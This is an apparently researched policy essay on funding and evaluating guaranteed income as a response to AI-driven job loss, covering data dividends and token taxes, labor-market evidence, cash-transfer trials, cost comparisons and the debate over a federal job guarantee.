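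If a company made $10 billion a year from Californians' data and the state charged it 5 percent to fund a data dividend, the state would collect $500 million. That would pay roughly 30 million adults about $17 each per year, or about 83,000 people $500 a month. Tubbs's plans in 2026 looked more like the second option, since he spoke of guaranteed income for people leaving homelessness. In that case, the money would come from AI and other technology companies, but recipients would qualify because they were poor. They wouldn't own any part of the companies, so the proposal was more modest than the "ownership stake" he had called for a year earlier.

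The hard part is deciding how much of a company's profit comes from data. A flat charge for each user would be easier to collect, but it would cost a struggling company as much per user as a very profitable one.

A robot tax or AI tax would charge companies for using the technology. The warehouse that replaced 100 packers used to pay about $268,000 a year in federal payroll tax on their $3.5 million in wages, and the packers paid the same amount out of those wages. Machines earn no wages, so the government loses both payments and the packers' income tax. A robot tax would have to raise more than $535,000 a year to replace those lost taxes before it raised any money for cash payments. The government would also need to define a robot, which is easy for a machine that packs boxes but harder for an accounting software update that lets a company hire two fewer clerks.

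Tom Steyer, a billionaire who ran for governor in the same primary and also lost, avoided that problem by proposing to tax AI use itself. In *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era*, he called for a "token tax" of a fraction of a cent on each unit of data that large technology companies process. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and AI companies commonly charge customers by the token. *Tom Steyer's tech and AI plan* (DiFeliciantonio and Katzenberger, 2026) reports that his wider plans included a state wealth fund financed by the AI boom.

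A data dividend fits Tubbs's claim that people helped create AI's value, and it could raise money whether or not anyone was laid off. A robot tax fits his argument about job loss, because it would bring in more as machines replaced more workers. But Tubbs wants payments in place before that happens, when a robot tax would raise very little, so the early years would need other funding, such as cannabis or property taxes.

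Thorbecke reports that opponents of guaranteed income have argued that taxing successful technology companies can stifle innovation. The objection is strongest against taxes on use. Suppose an AI company charges $5 per million tokens. A tax of one ten-thousandth of a cent per token would add $1, which most customers might accept. A tax of one hundredth of a cent would add $100 and destroy most of the business. Even a low rate would apply equally to a company that had fired its staff and a hospital that used AI to catch more tumors. A start-up would also owe the tax before it had made any profit.

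A tax on profits would do less damage of this kind, because a company would owe nothing until it made a profit. It could still discourage investors, who rely on a few large gains to make up for many failures. Public ownership of shares wouldn't raise the price of using AI, but a government that took the shares without paying for them would also frighten investors. Amodei is willing to consider taxes on AI companies, which suggests that at least one of their leaders doesn't think every such tax would be ruinous.

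The objection is also stronger against a single state than against the whole country, since a company can leave California more easily than it can give up the American market. That is a good reason to prefer federal money, as Tubbs did in 2024. By 2026 he was running for state office and proposing a data dividend to help with California's budget, and he didn't tell Henderson what rate he would charge.

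## Would guaranteed income help people who lose work to AI?

A guaranteed income of $500 a month would help people who lose work to AI, but it would replace only a small part of their pay. So far the people most affected seem to be young workers whom companies never hired, and unemployment insurance usually doesn't cover them. Their situation is a better argument for unconditional cash than the mass layoffs in many forecasts, though helping them doesn't require paying every adult.

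### How much work AI has displaced

AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States by late 2026. In *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics put unemployment at 4.0 percent in November, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. The number of unemployed people fell by 900,000 that year. But the labor force also shrank by 1 million, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), so the number of people with jobs barely changed.

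The best-known evidence of harm comes from the records of ADP, a company that processes pay for millions of American workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations more exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent by September 2025 relative to that of young workers in less exposed occupations, after accounting for changes that affected a whole company. In a revised version with data through June 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) put the gap at 19 percent. Most of the difference came from slower hiring, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

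The economists found no economy-wide displacement, and they don't claim that AI caused the entire gap among young workers. The gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and some of the trends began before generative AI.

Danish companies also slowed their hiring. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) compared employment at companies that first used AI in 2023 with each company's earlier trend. By late 2025, their employment had fallen 11 percent below trend relative to companies that didn't use AI. The whole gap came from companies with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent workers, which were too small a part of the economy to noticeably affect total employment. Companies that choose to adopt AI may also differ in other ways. In France, Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hiring of young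 people fell more in occupations exposed to AI, while total employment at companies that used AI heavily was not significantly different from that at other companies.

Evidence on new graduates is mixed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to follow graduates aged 22 to 25 through the summer of 2026. Their unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, even when the economists included people who wanted a job but weren't searching. But *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that the graduates most exposed to AI had initial employment declines of 5 percentage points and earnings declines of 13 percent, partly because they moved to lower-paying sectors. Both results could be right, because Fairlie and Wu's main comparison averages graduates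 of every major, and a programmer who takes a job in a shop still counts as employed.

The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) found no statewide surge in unemployment insurance claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. Claims did rise among college-educated workers in those occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology. Claims data would miss many of the young people in the ADP study, because someone who has never held a job usually can't file a claim.

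Direct counts of people who lost a job to AI differ widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks the cuts that employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, or 21 percent of all cuts, and 214,218 since 2023, according to the firm's figures in a Chinese news report, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). In a YouGov survey of 1,250 workers, described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. That would be about 5 million people across the labor force.

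Neither figure is reliable. Employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, many small cuts never reach the news, and workers often have to guess why they lost a job. The trend is also unclear. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that employers blamed AI for 28 percent of November's cuts, but Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) puts announced cuts for all reasons 41 percent below the same months of 2025.

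Forecasts of AI job loss go far beyond anything economists have measured. Brynjolfsson and colleagues recount Amodei's May 2025 prediction that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Altman has said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred, according to Fairlie and Wu. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* reviews 28 widely cited publications and groups together 13 publications finding that AI is causing or will cause significant displacement, so the group mixes measurements with predictions.

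People who expect large losses can fairly reply that companies often stop hiring before they lay anyone off, and that the ADP gap has kept widening. Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute told Semafor that people would move into other jobs because of comparative advantage. Even if AI were better at every task, companies would get the most from limited computing power by using it where AI's lead is greatest, and would leave other tasks to people. This is a good reason to expect jobs to exist, but not to expect them to pay as well as the old ones.

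Job losses among experienced workers would be better evidence. A weak hiring season could hardly explain it if people in their forties in occupations exposed to AI lost jobs faster than similarly educated people in other occupations, for several years and starting soon after their employers adopted AI. The forecasts of job loss would look much weaker if hiring of young workers recovered while companies kept adopting AI.

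### Small payments and lost wages

SEED's $6,000 a year would add 13 percent to a $46,000 salary, enough to cover a car repair, but it would leave someone who lost that salary $40,000 a year below their previous income. The payments would help more in a household with a second earner. If two people earned $46,000 each and one lost their job, $500 a month for each of them would raise the household's income from $46,000 to $58,000.

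The trial that Altman proposed in 2016 tested a larger payment. OpenResearch, the nonprofit that ran it, enrolled 3,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 in Illinois and Texas. It chose 1,000 of them at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years and paid the other 2,000, the comparison group, $50 a month.

The economist Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who received $1,000 a month were about 2 percentage points less likely to work than the comparison group. They worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, spent more time on leisure, and did not get better jobs. Their yearly income apart from the payments was about $1,500 lower, but they received $11,400 a year more from the trial, so they still had about $9,900 more. That figure does not count their partners, who also worked less. SEED was too small to detect an effect of this size.

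*ubi needs agi to make sense*, a commentary from the center-right American Enterprise Institute, quotes other results. Recipients spent most of the money and saved little, and their net worth hardly changed. Their stress and mental health improved a great deal at first, but the gains didn't last. The low savings matter for job loss because a recipient who lost work with nothing saved would have only the next payment to live on.

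Kevin Corinth, an economist at the institute, argues there that short trials probably understate how much a permanent, national program would reduce work. He may well be right, since people who know the payments will end have good reason to keep their jobs. But the harm from people working less depends on how many jobs there are. An employer may struggle to replace someone who cuts her hours when unemployment is 4.0 percent, but would find plenty of people who want those hours if AI had eliminated millions of jobs. The objection that cash discourages work is therefore strong today but would be much weaker in the future Amodei describes.

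According to ECAEF's *Not even robots can make*, an article from a free-market group, Finland's government ran a trial in 2017 and 2018 that paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month. Their employment did not rise significantly compared with a control group, but they reported less stress and more satisfaction with their lives.

Recent pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area, with funding from Google, paid about $1,300 a month for a year. That is $15,600, or about a third of a $46,000 salary. In Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), the New York Times reporter Eli Tan described a recipient in Santa Cruz, Ms. Weeks, who had a toddler and was attending community college. Her grandfather died about two months into the program, and her mother and sister moved in with her, so the money was soon supporting four people. Her case shows that one payment can have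 to support several people, but it can't establish whether cash helps people find work.

The Daily Economy's *What 122 Universal Basic Income Experiments Actually Show*, drawing on a review by Corinth and Hannah Mayhew, argues that cash does little to raise employment. That would be a serious failure in a job-placement program, but a payment to someone whose occupation has disappeared could still be worthwhile if it prevented an eviction while she retrained, even if she found work no sooner.

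A trial could test this by recruiting people within weeks of losing a job in an occupation exposed to AI, and graduates who can't find a first job. Researchers would randomly assign them to receive $500, $1,500 or $3,000 a month, or existing benefits alone, and follow their rent, debts, training and earnings for several years. If $500 prevented few evictions but $1,500 prevented many, the Stockton results would be a poor guide to how large a payment displaced workers need.

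### The cost of paying everyone

Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for November imply a population of about 279 million people aged 16 and over. Leaving out 16- and 17-year-olds gives roughly 270 million adults, more than the 233 million in Yang's older plan. Paying every adult $500 a month would cost about $1.6 trillion a year. Bourne told Semafor that $1,000 a month for every American, children included, would cost $3.7 trillion, or half the federal budget. By his figures, $500 a month for every adult would take a little over a fifth of the budget.

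A payment limited to people without jobs would cost far less. The table compares $500 a month with half of a $46,000 salary. It excludes administrative costs and assumes the number of recipients stays the same all year.

| Recipients | Number of people | Yearly cost at $500 a month | Yearly cost at half of a $46,000 salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every adult | 270 million | $1.6 trillion | $6.2 trillion |
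| Unemployed people, November 2026 | 6.9 million | $41 billion | $159 billion |
| Unemployed people, if the rate reached 10 percent | 17 million | $104 billion | $397 billion |

Even with unemployment at 10 percent, replacing half of that salary for everyone out of work would cost the government about a quarter as much as giving every adult $500. If the only purpose is to help people who lose jobs, a universal payment is a very expensive way to do it. Tubbs's argument about poverty is a reason to pay more than just the unemployed, but not to pay people who are well off.

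ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argues in *UBI* (2026) that supporters of universal basic income should wait until unemployment reaches 10 percent. Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator in New York, proposed an "AI Dividend" that would begin automatically when the economy met set conditions, and told Semafor it was an "insurance policy." Such a law could satisfy ITIF's condition without the delay that worries Tubbs. Similarly, Senator Ron Wyden's bill would double the length of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*.

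But a trigger based on unemployment can miss people who give up looking, as the past year's shrinking labor force suggests. Longer unemployment benefits would also do nothing for a graduate who never got a first job, while a guaranteed income with an income limit would cover her. If a third of adults qualified for $500 a month, the program would cost about $540 billion a year. That is far more than it would cost to pay only the unemployed, but the program would also reach the low-paid workers Tubbs had in mind from the start.

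### Cash or jobs

Tubbs rejects the idea that people get their dignity from a job, saying that "our dignity has to be attached to our personhood." In 2019 he told Kaufmann that an established politician had opposed SEED on the grounds that work gives people dignity. Tubbs replied that there was nothing dignified about how farmworkers were treated when they breathed pesticides and had no power to bargain, and that it was ridiculous to think women who cared for children without pay lacked dignity.

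Alondra Nelson, a scholar who helped draft the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, raised a different problem in The New Republic. "Work is also about how we create community," she said, adding that it shapes people's identities and that money alone doesn't replace this. She aimed this criticism at technologists who see work only as a burden, not at Tubbs, and her view is compatible with his. A translator who loses all her clients has the same worth as before and still deserves to eat, but she may also miss her colleagues and a craft she practiced for 20 years.

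Tubbs's reply is more convincing about poverty than about job loss from AI. His examples were people who were treated badly at work or who did unpaid work. AI also threatens jobs that people trained for and wanted to keep. Telling those workers that their dignity never depended on the job doesn't make up for losing it.

A job guarantee, a public promise of paid work to anyone who wants it, would try to replace both the wage and the workplace. Representative Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution for one in September 2026. Her office's announcement, *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026), links the proposal to the civil rights leader Coretta Scott King and the economist Sadie Alexander. The locally run jobs would pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee*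 (2026).

Full-time work at that rate pays $52,000 a year, nearly nine times as much as SEED did. Hiring all 6.9 million unemployed people would cost about $359 billion in wages, not counting equipment and supervisors, though the public would get their work in return. Many people who now earn less than $25 an hour would also apply, which would raise the cost. It would also push other employers to pay more, which supporters would welcome.

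Other Democrats have proposed narrower programs. Rep. Greg Casar introduced a bill to protect workers if AI causes mass unemployment (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). It would tax AI tokens to pay for jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly's bill would fund training and paid work that leads to a credential. In an endorsement of the bill, the Teamsters president Sean O'Brien praised its focus on "the dignity of work" (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). So Tubbs disagrees about dignity with some people on his own side as well as with conservatives.

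A job guarantee doesn't help people who can't take a job. About a third of SEED's recipients were disabled or stayed home to care for family. A job guarantee would also take longer to set up than a payment, because each new employee needs a useful task, a workplace and a supervisor. And a laid-off programmer might not get any more sense of identity from working on a road crew than from receiving a monthly check. King's combination of full employment and a guaranteed income would cover both people who can't work and those who want to.

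Many conservatives distrust cash payments because they share Nelson's view of work. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Universal Basic Income Is Still a Bad Idea* argues that supporters of UBI "promise liberation but would deliver dependence," and that people find a deeper happiness in success they have earned. In *Universal basic income is the wrong response to AI*, Rogan worries about children and cites economist Raj Chetty's research on those who escape poverty after moving to a better-off community, which Rogan describes as one where adults work. He concludes that a national UBI would entrench a culture of poverty.

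Chetty's research is about where children grow up and doesn't test cash payments. The drop in work in the OpenResearch trial was modest, and most people who had jobs kept working. People have less reason to stay out of work if their payments continue after they find a job than if they would lose them. Still, a three-year trial can't show what children learn from parents who have received payments for 15 years. And if jobs became scarce, children would see fewer adults going to work whether or not the government sent checks.

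In *The Fatal Trap UBI Boosters Keep Falling Into*, Widerquist urges UBI supporters to confront the belief that people who work less are worth less. This defense is more durable than promising that nobody will cut their hours, because the OpenResearch results already make that promise hard to keep.

Researchers could test part of the dispute by offering some displaced workers a public job and others the same income without a job, then comparing their health, friendships and later earnings. If both groups did equally well, the case for a job guarantee would depend mainly on the value of the work itself. If the group with jobs did much better, Nelson's concern would deserve more weight than most cash plans give it. But a trial couldn't settle whether someone who could work but would rather not has a right to public money.
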